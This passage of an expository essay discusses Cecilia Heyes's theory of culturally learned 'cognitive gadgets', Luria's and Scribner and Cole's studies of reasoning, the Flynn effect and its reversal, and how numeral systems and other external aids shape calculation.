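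Heyes thinks that selection acts largely on groups. She imagines two groups, one of which has more people who can accurately imitate whole-body movements. Its members dance together, stalk animals and throw spears more skilfully, and they cooperate better. The group therefore gains more members or founds more new groups, and its way of imitating spreads. This account of selection is the least developed part of the theory. Marco Del Giudice (2019), in *Cognitive gadgets*, doubts that such a process would be reliable or fast enough, and Heyes concedes that she has said little about how it would work.

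### Poverty and wealth of the stimulus

Heyes investigates where an ability comes from by comparing what a child can do with what the child could have learned. When a child's surroundings contain too little information to explain an ability, which linguists call "poverty of the stimulus", genes presumably supply the rest. In cases of "wealth", the surroundings contain enough information to explain the ability.

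A wealth of relevant experience shows only that a child could have learned the ability, so researchers also check whether the ability varies with the opportunity to learn it. Individual learning is the likely source if the ability varies with what children can discover for themselves, while culture is more likely if it varies with what other people teach or tell them.

These comparisons can mislead. Children whose parents often talk about thoughts and feelings may be good at mindreading because of those conversations, or because the whole family is good with language. An experiment that trains some children and not others is more convincing, but most of the evidence is observational.

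### The genetic starter kit

Heyes doesn't think that babies begin as blank slates. She proposes that genetic evolution changed the human mind in several small ways.

Humans became more tolerant of one another and more motivated by social rewards. Their skulls have become more feminine in shape over the past 200,000 years, which suggests lower levels of male hormones and less aggression. Tolerance lets children learn from many people besides their mothers.

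Babies also attend to people from birth. Newborns turn their heads further to follow a face-like triangle of dark blobs than the same triangle upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. By two to four months they tend to look where someone else's eyes move. Heyes thinks babies can learn this habit through ordinary reward learning, starting from their preference for faces, because following a gaze often leads them to something interesting.

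Finally, humans gained more powerful general abilities. They probably form associations faster than other apes and learn more of them at once. They also have better executive functions, which include holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between tasks.

Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel suspect that even executive functions are gadgets. They note that people normally prefer repeating a task to switching, but rewarding switches weakens this preference. Training in one executive task also seldom improves performance in others, as one might expect if people learn each skill separately. Heyes now finds the proposal plausible, though she wonders how wild animals would get enough social contact to develop such functions. If Braem and Hommel are right, culture may have shaped some of the attention processes that help produce the g factor.

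On Heyes's theory, general mechanisms build specialised ones. This conflicts with Pinker's view that language is an instinct, and with the wider idea that evolution gave the mind many inborn modules, each for its own job. It conflicts much less with the view that humans have an unusually powerful general ability to learn, because gadgets depend on such an ability. Heyes and a defender of general intelligence could agree about which mental abilities newborns have and still disagree about how much someone could achieve with that general ability if they had nobody to learn from.

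### Imitation

When a boy copies a man who has clasped his hands behind his back, the sight of the man's hands is nothing like the feeling of clasping his own. The boy has to match the two, a difficulty psychologists call the correspondence problem. In the late 1970s Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns could imitate facial expressions and hand movements, and many psychologists concluded that babies inherit a solution to it.

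The evidence from newborns now looks much weaker. A large study in 2016 followed babies over time, tested 11 gestures and found no imitation of any of them. In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, the philosopher Rachael Brown reports that a later meta-analysis also found no clear evidence of newborn imitation, though it couldn't rule out that poor methods were hiding a real ability.

Heyes argues that children learn to match the sight of a movement to the feeling of making it, one movement at a time. When a baby watches her own hand close, she sees and feels the movement together, so the two become linked. She can't see her own face, but she can link the feeling of smiling to the sight of a smile by looking in a mirror or when an adult smiles back at her. Dancing or exercising in time with other people creates links for movements of more of the body. Once she has enough of these links,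 she can imitate a new sequence by combining movements she already knows.

Two kinds of experiment support this. People don't usually imitate robots, but after brief training in which they made a movement while watching a robot make the same one, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. Training can also abolish or reverse imitation. People who watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. They should have managed both if they had a general inborn ability to translate sight into action, but not if they relied on links between particular sights and particular movements.

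The training studies show that experience can change imitation in adults, but babies might still start with some inborn links that experience later overwrites. Whiten also doubts that babies get enough of the right experience. Parents spend most of their time cooking, feeding and changing nappies, and a baby gets no sign of which of their movements matches one of her own. Heyes agrees that researchers need better records of what children experience every day.

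Claudio Tennie describes the imitation of apes raised among humans as a gadget that humans have lent them. One study in effect tested whether apes could pass it on. Loulis, a ten-month-old chimpanzee, joined four chimpanzees that had learned signs from people, and for more than five years people mostly used only seven signs in front of him. Researchers reported that he learned 51 signs. In later recordings he used only four, all close to gestures that chimpanzees make without training, and he imitated the others' signs much less than they imitated signs. The gadget evidently didn't last when apes had to teach it. Tennie suspects that human ways of raising the young may work properly only on human young.

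### Mindreading

Psychologists often test mindreading with a false-belief task. For example, a child sees someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must understand that the first person still believes the toy is in the box.

Heyes's best evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. Those who learned Nicaraguan Sign Language early in its history had very few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. A later group, about ten years younger, learned the language when it had more of these signs. The older group were less likely to pass a false-belief test, despite having had about ten more years to observe people and reflect on their own minds. Rita McNamara and Tia Neha add that the same people did better once they had more words for mental states. This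 is a natural experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the results are hard to explain if people figure out how minds work mainly by themselves.

Other evidence suggests that conversation isn't essential to mindreading. McNamara and Neha describe societies in which people disapprove of discussing what others are thinking. Children there tend to pass false-belief tests later, but they do pass, whereas a child in a society without writing never learns to read. So mindreading must also have another source, whether an inborn ability, the child's own observations or less direct teaching.

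Studies of eye movements also suggest that babies and apes can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. If they understand the belief, mindreading begins before anyone could have taught it through conversation. Heyes thinks they may instead be responding to simpler things, such as colours and movements, or using a separate, more basic system. In support, she notes that giving adults a second demanding task disrupts deliberate mindreading but not the automatic kind.

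Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, object that Heyes reduces social life to stimulus and response and neglects joint attention, in which a baby and an adult attend to something together. Heyes would answer that babies' preference for faces and ordinary reward learning can produce joint attention. These may explain why a baby looks where an adult is looking, but it is less clear that they explain the sense of sharing something.

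### Choosing teachers and learning language

Another gadget Heyes discusses is the use of explicit rules for choosing whom to learn from. Many animals learn more from some individuals than from others, usually because those individuals attract their attention. From the age of about four or five, people can also follow explicit rules, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet. These rules vary between cultures. Fijians, for instance, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

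Heyes argues that children learn language using a general ability to learn sequences. People who are better at learning artificial sequences tend to be better at grammar, and adults correct children's grammatical mistakes more often than some linguists had assumed. Heyes writes about the subject as an outsider, and she accepts that evidence may not settle whether part of language is inborn. This is partly because some linguists now place the inborn part in a hidden language of thought, which is hard to test by studying ordinary speech.

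### Twins and brain scans

Del Giudice accuses Heyes of citing evidence selectively. She cited a study of two-year-olds as showing that identical twins were no more alike in imitation than fraternal twins, but the identical twins were more alike, and the researchers put the heritability of imitation at 30%. Another study, which she left out, put it at 45%. For mindreading, she cited a study of five-year-olds that found no difference between the two kinds of twin, while several others had estimated heritability at 15 to 35%.

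Heyes admitted that she had misreported the imitation study. She replied that her case rests on experiments and that genes might affect imitation indirectly, through attention or motivation.

Del Giudice also argues that heritability is a poor test of the theory. Interest in chess and aptitude for it are about 40 to 50% heritable, although chess, like reading, is a product of culture. Conversely, if everyone had the same genes for an ability, its heritability would be close to zero. So his figures correct Heyes's account of the evidence, and his argument shows that she can't use low heritability as evidence for gadgets. But by the same argument, his figures do little to show that imitation or mindreading is inborn.

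Gian Domenico Iannetti and Giorgio Vallortigara criticise Heyes's use of brain imaging. A region on the left side of the brain, which some researchers call the visual word form area, responds more strongly to written sentences in literate people than in illiterate people. But the region also responds to images unrelated to words, and many simple kinds of learning change brain activity. A stronger response therefore doesn't prove that the brain has acquired a new mechanism. Heyes replies more generally that such critics confuse the brain's hardware with its software. That distinction makes scans less relevant to her claim, so she can't rely on them either. Her argument about literacy doesn't need them, because reading lessons plainly give people a new ability.

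### How cultural learning could begin

If people need imitation and similar skills to learn from their culture, and culture supplies those skills, it is hard to see how the first gadgets arose. Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, propose an explanation that starts from the simple social learning humans share with many animals and adds five steps.

1. Children learn useful skills from their parents, and people with better skills have more children.
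2. Children also learn whom to watch, by noticing whom their parents watch.
3. People form explicit rules, such as learning toolmaking from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools.
4. Learners can now find the best teachers, so small improvements spread quickly.
5. Groups that are better at imitation and other cultural learning attract newcomers, whose children pick up those abilities.

Change is slow at first because it depends on who has more children. It speeds up when a skill can spread by attracting learners, since one good toolmaker can teach far more people than she could raise.

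Some of the early steps have parallels today. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and there is evidence that mothers who do it have more offspring. Children of three and four are more likely to learn from an adult they have seen other adults watching. Birch and Heyes think explicit rules began to matter about 700,000 years ago, when people may have lived in networks of 60 to 120. In a group that size, a child who only followed her parents' gaze might never find the best toolmaker.

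The proposal offers an explanation of how learners identify the most skilled person, which Henrich's model of population size assumes they can do. But it remains a hypothesis about events that left few traces. It also gives genes a substantial role in the origin of cultural learning, because explicit rules require working memory and deliberate thought, which Birch and Heyes attribute to earlier genetic evolution.

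### Speed, and whether genes took over

Heyes looked for but did not find signs of genetic assimilation in imitation and language, such as people learning natural versions of a task faster than unnatural ones. Genetic assimilation occurs when a trait that once depended on experience comes under genetic control. One might expect natural selection to have favoured genes that made such useful skills easier to learn, but Heyes suggests that gadgets need to change too quickly for genes to keep up. For example, a group may adopt new gestures or rituals, and its members must be able to imitate them.

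Brown disputes the claim that cognitive gadgets can evolve quickly. A bow-maker can alter one part of a bow without changing the archer's body, but a mental mechanism is tied into the rest of the mind and body, and people can only partly see how it works, so it is harder to improve. Brown therefore compares gadgets to a forelimb rather than a bow, and expects them to evolve about as slowly as genetic traits do.

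This doesn't refute the theory, as Brown acknowledges, because Heyes's main evidence comes from experiments. Birch and Heyes allow hundreds of thousands of years for the refinement of explicit learning rules. Literacy spread faster, and more than 80% of people now have a mechanism that nobody had 6,000 years ago, but it had the help of deliberate teaching programmes, which older gadgets would have lacked. If those older gadgets did change slowly, Heyes loses her explanation of why genes never caught up.

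Eva Jablonka, Simona Ginsburg and Daniel Dor think that genes did partly adapt to language. Language may have begun as a cultural invention half a million years ago, and since then evolution has adapted the mouth, larynx and breathing muscles to speech. They see no reason why it would not have adapted the brain too. Rapid language change would not prevent this, because genes could make language easier to learn without fixing any particular grammar. Heyes accepts the changes to the mouth and larynx but asks for evidence of similar changes in the mind.

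Heyes is right that nobody has yet shown genetic changes specific to imitation, mindreading or language, but her best example, reading, can't rule them out. We can be confident that we didn't evolve genetic changes specifically for reading because writing is recent. If imitation, mindreading and language are hundreds of thousands of years old, there was plenty of time for genetic changes that support them to evolve.

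### Is scientific reasoning a gadget?

Scientific skills, like reading, are too recent for genes to have evolved specially for them. It is harder to say whether they are mechanisms of thought or just more things that people know. Heyes classes scientific theories as grist, her term for what people know. She names causal understanding as a likely gadget but doesn't examine it in detail.

Controlling variables means changing one thing at a time to find out what it does. Someone with the weighted wheel from the Lille experiment could move one weight, leave the other three alone and compare the speeds. The same procedure works on seeds, drugs or computer programs, so it is more like a way of thinking than a belief about wheels. Heyes already counts explicit rules for choosing whom to copy, such as a rule about boat builders, as gadgets, and there seems to be no reason to exclude a rule about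 experiments. She also accepts specialised skills for chess or the abacus, so a gadget need not be widespread.

Constructing a proof is harder to classify. A mathematician uses general methods, such as assuming the opposite of a claim and deriving a contradiction, but also relies on hundreds of known theorems. The methods look like mills and the theorems like grist, but a theorem can also become a way of solving problems. Edward Baggs, Vicente Raja and Michael Anderson raise this difficulty about gadgets in general, arguing that grist can sometimes be part of a mill. Heyes concedes that the metaphor is imperfect, because mental mechanisms turn beliefs and skills into more beliefs and skills.

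Other writers use the term more loosely. The blog Overcoming Bias lists causal, logical and mathematical reasoning among plausible gadgets, without offering evidence for each. *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Hallgren, 2025) applies the term to frameworks that determine what kinds of information AI agents can represent and communicate. Even a scientific theory might be a gadget in this sense, because learning a theory can change what someone notices. But if every influential idea is a gadget, the claim that culture builds mechanisms becomes true almost by definition.

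Scientific methods may also fail another part of Heyes's definition, that selection among cultural variants, not design by human minds, shaped gadgets. Scientists deliberately devised many of their methods and can explain why they work. Other methods may have spread because researchers who used them got better results and attracted more students, which is closer to the process Heyes describes. A method with both kinds of history would be partly a gadget and partly an invention, and the individuals who thought of it would deserve some of the credit.

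Either way, students usually learn these methods from other people, and the cultural argument requires only that. Whether the methods become new mechanisms matters more for how well students can apply them to unfamiliar problems. For example, controlling variables is a routine for a student who does it only in chemistry lessons, but it becomes something closer to a gadget if she starts using it to find out what is wrong with her bicycle.

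## Abstract reasoning and the Flynn effect

A method such as controlling variables is useful only to someone willing to reason about situations they have never seen. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria wanted to know whether people do this naturally or have to learn it. In 1931 and 1932 he went to Central Asia, where the government was bringing schools and collective farms to villages in which few people could read.

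### Luria's interviews

In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes five groups of people, from illiterate women in remote villages to women at a teacher-training school. His team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires and gradually introduced tasks that resembled local riddles.

In one task, the researchers showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which one didn't belong. People with some schooling usually remove the log, because the other three are tools. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of 30, wouldn't remove anything, because he thought a saw was no use without wood. When the researchers told him that another man had chosen only the three tools, Rakmat guessed that the man already had plenty of firewood. People with as little as a year or two of schooling sorted objects by category.

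Another task was a syllogism, an argument in which two statements together imply a third. The researchers told people that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager replied that he had only seen a black bear, saying, "We always speak only of what we see." The researchers repeated the problem several times, but he insisted that only someone who had been there could answer. A young man who was listening then gave the expected answer.

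Luria concluded that people without schooling had not learned to draw conclusions from syllogisms. But the villager may have followed the logic and declined to reason from a premise he couldn't verify. People usually ask questions about bears to learn facts, and he wouldn't vouch for a fact on a stranger's word. He said he could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear, which is a sensible rule for judging testimony. When the researchers asked whether cotton could grow in England, he said it wouldn't grow if the place was cold. Other villagers gave the expected answer about cotton once the researchers asked what followed from the words alone.

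Some of Luria's evidence is harder to explain this way. He asked people to repeat a syllogism that began with the premise that precious metals do not rust. One person repeated the premise as precious metals do rust, and another turned the syllogism into two unrelated questions. Someone who understood the argument and merely disliked it should have been able to repeat it more accurately.

Still, the ability to draw the conclusion does not seem to come from school. Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, gave syllogisms to children aged four and five. Some were about imaginary creatures, so the children had no experience to consult. Under some conditions the children reasoned correctly. School may add the habit of accepting a premise for the sake of argument. Pupils need this habit in algebra, where many sentences begin "let x be".

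Luria's groups also differed in more than schooling. Some of the people with a little education ran collective farms, which gave them practice in planning and in dealing with strangers. Huettig (2021) explains that Luria and his colleague Lev Vygotsky already expected modernisation to transform people's thinking. The villagers may also have had good reason to be careful about what they told visitors during a political upheaval.

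### Literacy without school

Luria's better-educated groups had both attended school and begun to read, so his interviews can't separate the effects of schooling from those of literacy. The two can be separated among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that the Vai had invented the script about 150 years earlier and that 20 to 25% of Vai men could use it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers, and used it for letters, business accounts and lists of gifts at funerals.

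Scribner and Cole gave more than 700 Vai adults a set of tasks that included sorting and verbal reasoning. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all.

Vai literacy was associated with some narrower skills. The researchers taught people a board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, much as a letter-writer has to inform an absent reader. Literate men gave far more of the necessary information. The Vai script has no spaces between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they recognise words. Advanced readers were better than others at understanding recorded sentences that a speaker had broken into syllables, but had no advantage when the breaks came between words.

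So reading, Heyes's clearest example of a cognitive gadget, doesn't seem to lead to abstract reasoning. Scribner and Cole suggest that school encourages such reasoning because it gives pupils so much practice in treating each problem as one of a type. They did not assume that pupils would use this habit outside school. Their results are also correlations, and children already good at such tasks may have stayed in school longer. Some people who couldn't read did well on every task, so school can't be the only source of these skills.

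### The rise in test scores

Schooling spread across much of the world during the twentieth century, and average scores on intelligence tests rose. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the New Zealand social scientist who documented it in the 1980s.

The rise is easy to miss because test publishers keep the average IQ at about 100. They give a new test to a large, representative sample, set the average result at 100, and count 15 points for each standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Suppose the average person in 1950 solves 30 puzzles out of 60, and the standard deviation is 10. By 1980 the average person solves 36, which is an IQ of 109 on the 1950 scale. The publisher then re-norms the test by giving it to a new sample and setting 36 as the score for an IQ of 100. Researchers detect the rise by scoring people against old norms or by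 using a test that has stayed the same for decades.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. The gains varied by type of test.

| Type of test | Typical task | Average gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Completing a pattern | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognising a cube after turning it in the mind | 3.0 |
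| Full-scale | A mixture of many tasks | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | Explaining the meaning of a word | 2.1 |

The full-scale gain is about 30 points over the whole period. Taken literally, it would mean the average person in 1909 would score about 70 by recent standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn at first thought the gains were too large to be real gains in intelligence.

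The largest gains were on pattern puzzles, which psychologists had designed to require almost no knowledge and which many considered nearly free of culture. This was also a surprise, because if culture were raising scores, one would expect vocabulary to rise most, since it depends on books and lessons.

### What a matrix puzzle rewards

The best-known pattern puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices. A typical item shows a grid with one empty cell, and the test-taker chooses the figure that completes it. Here is an invented example, described in words.

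| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, square | square, triangle | circle, triangle |
| Row 2 | triangle, star | star, cross | triangle, cross |
| Row 3 | cross, circle | circle, square | ? |

In the first row, the square appears in the left and middle cells but not in the right one. The same is true of the star in the second row. The rule is to drop whatever the first two cells share and keep the rest, so the answer is a cross and a square.

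A circle's shape doesn't determine its role in the puzzle, since the same circle stays in the first row and disappears in the third. To solve the puzzle, a person has to stop thinking of the shapes as particular things and give them temporary roles, such as "the one that appears twice". Pupils practise something very similar when they spend years replacing numbers with letters in algebra, but Rakmat, who wanted to keep the log with the saw, would have had little use for it in his daily work.

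In 2013, the psychologists Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum compared old and recent answers to Raven's puzzles and found evidence of such a change. People born around 1940 had more trouble than people born around 1990 with rules that depended on roles of this kind.

Flynn's own explanation is that people gradually put on "scientific spectacles", meaning that they became used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. He liked to ask what dogs and rabbits have in common. An American in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* quotes a passage in which Flynn uses Luria's white bears to make the same point.

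His explanation accounts for the relative size of the gains, because the largest came on the tests that reward these habits most. It explains their timing less well. Pietschnig and Voracek found that fluid scores rose fastest between 1924 and 1935, at more than nine points per decade, and it is hard to believe that people's habits of thought changed faster then than at any time since.

### Food, health, families and guessing

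Better nutrition could explain both the early gains and the later slowdown, since its benefits should level off once most people are well fed. Poorly nourished people tend to do especially badly on fluid tests. But better nutrition in early life alone should have raised children's scores as much as adults'. Pietschnig and Voracek found clearly larger gains among adults on fluid and spatial tests, so something later in life must also have contributed. The same problem applies to the decline in childhood disease. In the United States, restrictions on lead in paint and petrol may have added four or five IQ points since the 1970s, but they came too late to explain the earlier rise.

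Families became smaller, which might have given each child more adult attention. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites a study of Norwegian conscripts in which a decline in large families explained part of the rise. But Pietschnig and Voracek found that, across countries, gains since 1960 were larger where birth rates were higher.

People have also become more used to tests and readier to guess, which helps on multiple-choice puzzles. Studies that corrected for guessing found smaller but still substantial gains, and scores were already rising before such tests became common. Computers and television are unlikely to be the main cause, because children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 with little access to either.

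Henrich and Muthukrishna favour a cultural explanation and point to where the gains occurred. Scores in rural American towns rose sharply early in the twentieth century, when schools, roads and railways reached them. The same thing happened in Guatemala about fifty years later, and then among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. That pattern fits Flynn's explanation, but roads also bring food and medicine, which may have raised scores too.

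### How much a year of school adds

Researchers can estimate the effect of school more directly. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets from three kinds of study, covering more than 600,000 people. In studies of people who had similar scores as children but later got different amounts of education, each extra year added about 1.2 IQ points. In studies of laws that made children stay at school longer, a year added about 2.1 points. Studies comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school found a difference of about 5.2 points. Most of these children were still at school, so part of the benefit may fade.

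Studies of laws that require longer schooling are especially useful because these laws keep all sorts of pupils at school, including those who would have left. If every additional year of schooling raised IQ by 2.1 points, a country that added six years to the average education would gain about 13 points, which is a large part of a 30-point rise but less than half.

Losing school seems to lower scores. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* reports that students tested during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 scored about 6.5 points below a 2012 sample and 7.6 below a 2002 one. The pandemic also caused stress and isolation, and the students had less recent practice at taking tests, so lost lessons may explain only part of the difference.

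Pietschnig and Voracek accept that education contributed to the Flynn effect but argue that it can't explain the large gains on fluid tests. That argument holds only if school mainly gives people knowledge. The Vai results suggest that school also changes how people sort and reason. If so, it may have contributed more to the fluid gains than Pietschnig and Voracek allow.

### How small advantages grow

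High heritability doesn't rule out a large rise in everyone's scores, as the example of reading lessons showed. William Dickens and Flynn argued in 2001 that a small change in the environment could be enough to raise scores by 30 points, although a rise that large seems to need a very large change. They used basketball as an example. A boy who is slightly quicker than his friends enjoys the game more, plays more often and gets onto a team with a coach. His small advantage brings him a better environment, which increases the advantage.

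Suppose each point of skill leads to enough extra practice to add another half point. An initial gain of 1 point then adds 0.5, which adds 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. Now suppose everybody is improving, so people also learn from more skilful classmates and colleagues, and each point adds 0.8 instead of 0.5. The total becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, so a change that directly gives everyone 4 points ends up giving them 20.

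This also explains why twin studies could lead researchers to attribute much of the effect of practice to genes. Identical twins start with the same slight advantages, so they tend to end up in similar environments, even when they grow up apart.

The model doesn't identify what started the rise. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so choosing a suitable value could make the model fit almost any gain. Pietschnig and Voracek noted in 2015 that nobody had tested the model directly.

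### Rises and falls between brothers

In several countries the gains have slowed, stopped or reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in 13 countries. One proposed explanation is that less able people have more children, which would lower a population's average even if nothing else changed.

The scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested whether the fall came from a change in which families were having children by comparing brothers born between 1962 and 1991. If it did, a man born in 1985 should on average score as well as his brother born in 1978. They found both the rise and the fall within families, so the causes must be things that changed between one brother's childhood and the next. Bratsberg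 also notes in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that men with low scores were not having more children than other men.

The comparison strongly supports an environmental cause but doesn't show which one. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two possibilities. People now use digital devices for calculations they once did themselves, and some words in the vocabulary test have gone out of date.

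### Whether the tests still measure the same thing

If a test includes an outdated word, a recruit today may score lower than a recruit in 1954 with the same verbal ability, because he has never heard the word used. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score whichever generation they belong to. Without it, a change in scores may not reflect a change in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

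In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked five sets of results and concluded that the tests were not invariant between generations. Some subtests had become easier or harder for people of equal ability.

A related objection is that the gains are not gains in g, the factor that summarises the correlations between tests. The three tests used earlier to calculate g had loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. If everyone's g rose by 10 points and nothing else changed, vocabulary scores would rise by 8 points, arithmetic by 7 and puzzles by 6. But puzzle scores have risen about twice as much as vocabulary scores. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) similarly correlate the gain on each test with its loading and conclude that the Flynn effect is not a rise in g. But such studies have given conflicting results,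 and the argument depends on which tests have the highest loadings. Pietschnig and Voracek give vocabulary tests the highest loadings, while many psychologists regard matrix puzzles as one of the best measures of g.

The newest studies mostly support the objection. The Norwegian armed forces have used the same test since 1954, with sections on patterns, words and arithmetic. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that scores rose until 1993 mainly on patterns and later fell mainly on words and arithmetic. Neither trend reflected a change in general ability. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of results from 1909 to 2025, reports trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. Older Europeans have also improved at some tasks without a rise in g, according to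 SHARE's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, an account of a 2026 study.

Changes in what the tests measure can't explain every reversal, though. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports falling scores on reasoning tests that measured the same thing throughout. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. One possible reason is that people are becoming more specialised, so that a person's score on one kind of test predicts their scores on the others less well.

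Defenders of Flynn's explanation can accept most of this. If people have learned a new way of approaching puzzles, the puzzles no longer measure quite what they measured in people who had to work out that approach themselves. Consistent with this, Fox and Mitchum found that when people from the older and younger generations had the same total score, the older person had typically worked out more of the rules. But outdated words and extra guessing would also make tests non-invariant, so non-invariance alone is not evidence that people acquired new habits of thought.

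### Better at some things

If the gains are real skills but not general ones, a culture can make a whole population better at one kind of reasoning without making anyone more intelligent in general. That supports the premise that people learn many of their thinking skills from others. It also weakens the idea that skill with abstract problems comes directly from a general intellect, since the skill improved a great deal while g apparently did not. Within a generation, g still summarises the differences between people.

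It is uncertain how much these skills help in science. Chess champions have become younger, and the numbers of patents and scientific papers have grown. Some researchers see these trends as signs of rising ability, but chess players also have better training now, and there are far more scientists than before. Scribner and Cole found that the skills Vai men gained from letter-writing helped only with closely related tasks, and skill at matrix puzzles may be similarly limited.

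Learned skills can also disappear when nobody needs them, as may be happening with mental arithmetic in Norway. In many small-scale societies, children learn to navigate forest or desert on trips away from home. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that children who go to school often develop this skill less fully. If foragers had designed the first intelligence tests around skills like this, scores might have fallen as schools spread.

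## Notation, diagrams and other external aids to thought

Many intelligence tests include mental arithmetic. Engineers and mathematicians usually write, draw and look things up in tables instead, using notation that other people designed, mostly long ago.

An external representation is a numeral, diagram, table or other mark that people use to do part of their thinking. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, also include physical arrangements that enforce a rule. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time. The player doesn't have to remember that only the top disk on a peg can move, because the others are stuck underneath it. If the disks lay loose on a table, the player would have to keep that rule in mind.

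### Three roles and how to test for them

An external aid can store information, make a step in thinking easier, or make a new thought possible, and each of these roles needs a different test.

| Role | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | A shopping list | Take the aid away and remind the person of what was on it. They should do as well as before. |
| Making a step easier | A map instead of written directions | Give the same information in another form. People should still succeed, but more slowly or with more mistakes. |
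| Making a thought possible | Possibly, words for large exact numbers | Give the task and plenty of time to people who have never had the aid or anything like it. They should fail. |

Taking an aid away from someone who has used it for years is a poor test of whether the aid made a thought possible, because they may have learned to picture it. People who have never had the aid may also differ from its users in other ways, such as schooling. "Possible" has to mean within a lifetime, since nobody can show what a person would achieve with unlimited time.

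### Multiplying 47 by 36

Long multiplication with ordinary numerals goes like this.

1. 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
2. 4 × 6 = 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. The first row is 282.
3. 7 × 3 = 21. Write 1 in the tens column and carry 2.
4. 4 × 3 = 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. The second row is 141, which means 1,410 because it starts in the tens column.
5. Add the two rows, column by column, to get 1,692.

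That makes ten small steps: four multiplications, two additions of a carried digit and four columns to add up. The person must know 45 products, from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, and 45 sums, as well as what to do with a zero.

In the additive style of Roman numerals, which writes four as IIII, 47 is XXXXVII and 36 is XXXVI. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm use this style in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*. One way to multiply the two numbers is to multiply each of the seven symbols in 47 by each of the five in 36, which gives 35 products.

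| Products | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 of X × X | 12 Cs |
| 7 of X × V | 7 Ls |
| 10 of X × I | 10 Xs |
| 1 of V × V | 2 Xs and 1 V |
| 3 of V × I | 3 Vs |
| 2 of I × I | 2 Is |

The total is 12 Cs, 7 Ls, 12 Xs, 4 Vs and 2 Is. The person then trades smaller symbols for larger ones, such as two Vs for an X or five Xs for an L. After 12 trades, the result is MDCLXXXXII, or 1,692.

The Roman method takes 47 steps instead of ten, but it needs far less memory. Apart from the rule that multiplying by I changes nothing, this example uses only three products (V × V, V × X and X × X) and five rules for trading. A clerk could save steps by noticing that four Xs times three Xs make twelve Cs, but he would then need to know that 4 × 3 = 12, which the Roman method doesn't otherwise require.

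According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, Romans calculated by moving counters on a board marked with lines for ones, tens and hundreds, and used Roman numerals to write down the result. The board was itself a good external representation. Place-value numerals can be used for both calculating and recording, and they leave the working on the page, where someone else can check it.

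Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain what the columns contribute. The 4 in 47 means four tens, so it has both a value, four, and a power, tens. To multiply it by the 3 in 36, a person has to:

1. find the two powers (tens and tens);
2. combine them (tens times tens makes hundreds);
3. find the two values (4 and 3);
4. multiply the values (12);
5. attach the power (12 hundreds).

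In place-value numerals a digit's position shows its power, so a person can read the information needed for steps 1, 2 and 5 from the page. Steps 3 and 4 depend on memory, because the shape of "4" doesn't show the quantity four. The ancient Greeks wrote 40 as the letter mu and 30 as lambda. Nothing in the shape or position of a mu shows either the four or the tens, so a person using Greek numerals has to do all five steps mentally.

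Zhang and Norman also point out that a larger base makes the multiplication tables harder to memorise. The Babylonians counted in base 60, which has 1,770 products to learn, compared with 45 in base 10. Binary has only one, 1 × 1, but its numerals are longer, so 47 becomes 101111. No numeral system is best in every respect, and the best choice depends partly on what its users find hard.

### Why a diagram can beat a text

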